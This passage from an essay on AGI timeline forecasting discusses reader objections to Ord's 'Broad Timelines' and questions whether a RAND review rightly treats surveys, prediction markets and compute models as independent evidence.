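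Readers who replied to *Broad Timelines* mostly accepted wide distributions but disputed what follows from them. One commenter, who gave full automation of AI research a 25% chance within two and a half years and 50% within five, thought most people should still focus on early dates. The commenter argued that early scenarios are riskier, that they are easier to plan for because less will have changed, and that work aimed at them usually remains useful if AGI comes late. Another commenter doubted Ord's claim that the AI safety community already hedges strongly against early dates, since it puts much less effort into delaying AGI than into making it safe.

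A third commenter objected that Ord's milestones were vague, since AI that could take over, AI that makes half of all people unemployable and AI that doubles technological progress might arrive years apart. Ord agreed but knew of no precise definition that would serve his purpose. He pointed out that a forecast for automating 99% of remote jobs can depend on the hardest few jobs, which people might keep for legal or personal reasons unrelated to when AI becomes dangerous. His answer makes sense for someone planning a career, but the vagueness remains a problem for anyone who wants to combine his forecast with other people's.

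### Same data, different conclusions

The RAND review offers some support for Ord. It reports that people with similar training, who work in the same organisations and look at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines. The review doesn't measure how often this happens, but the August AI Futures update is one example. Its three authors used the same model, and their 90% dates were decades apart.

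The review attributes much of the disagreement to different views on whether current methods are enough for AGI, how quickly the economy would adopt it, and how fast AI would improve after reaching human level. If people with the same data can still disagree about these questions, a forecaster with an unusual date hasn't necessarily overlooked anything, and excluding her forecast may remove one side of an open question.

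The review is less convincing on agreement between forecasting approaches. It describes expert surveys, prediction markets and compute models as "independent" approaches, and therefore treats their common shift toward earlier dates as a stronger signal. It also rates the robustness of this shift as high, on a scale meant to reflect independence.

Surveys, prediction markets and forecasting models use different people and procedures, so an error peculiar to one method, such as a badly worded survey question, is unlikely to explain the whole shift. But all three respond to the same news. Prediction markets often move soon after a major AI model release, researchers see the same releases before they answer the next survey, and modellers update their inputs with data on the same systems. If the errors of each pair of approaches had a correlation of 0.5, the three together would be equivalent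 to 1.5 independent lines of evidence. At a correlation of 0.8, they would be equivalent to only 1.15.

The review itself contains most of the evidence against independence. It notes that few people build compute models, and that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can cause correlated errors. It also acknowledges that the companies spending the most on AI often make the most aggressive forecasts, so their spending doesn't independently confirm those forecasts. It cites as further support an "independent" European assessment that found AGI plausible between 2030 and 2040 or earlier, but that assessment reviewed the same evidence, and RAND published both.

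Forecasts from different methods can also move in the same direction and still disagree on a date. The review gives a date of about 2033 for the forecasting site Metaculus and 2047 for the survey of AI researchers. Part of that gap exists because Metaculus's definition of AGI is easier to meet, and a forecaster should account for such differences before deciding that either date is implausible.
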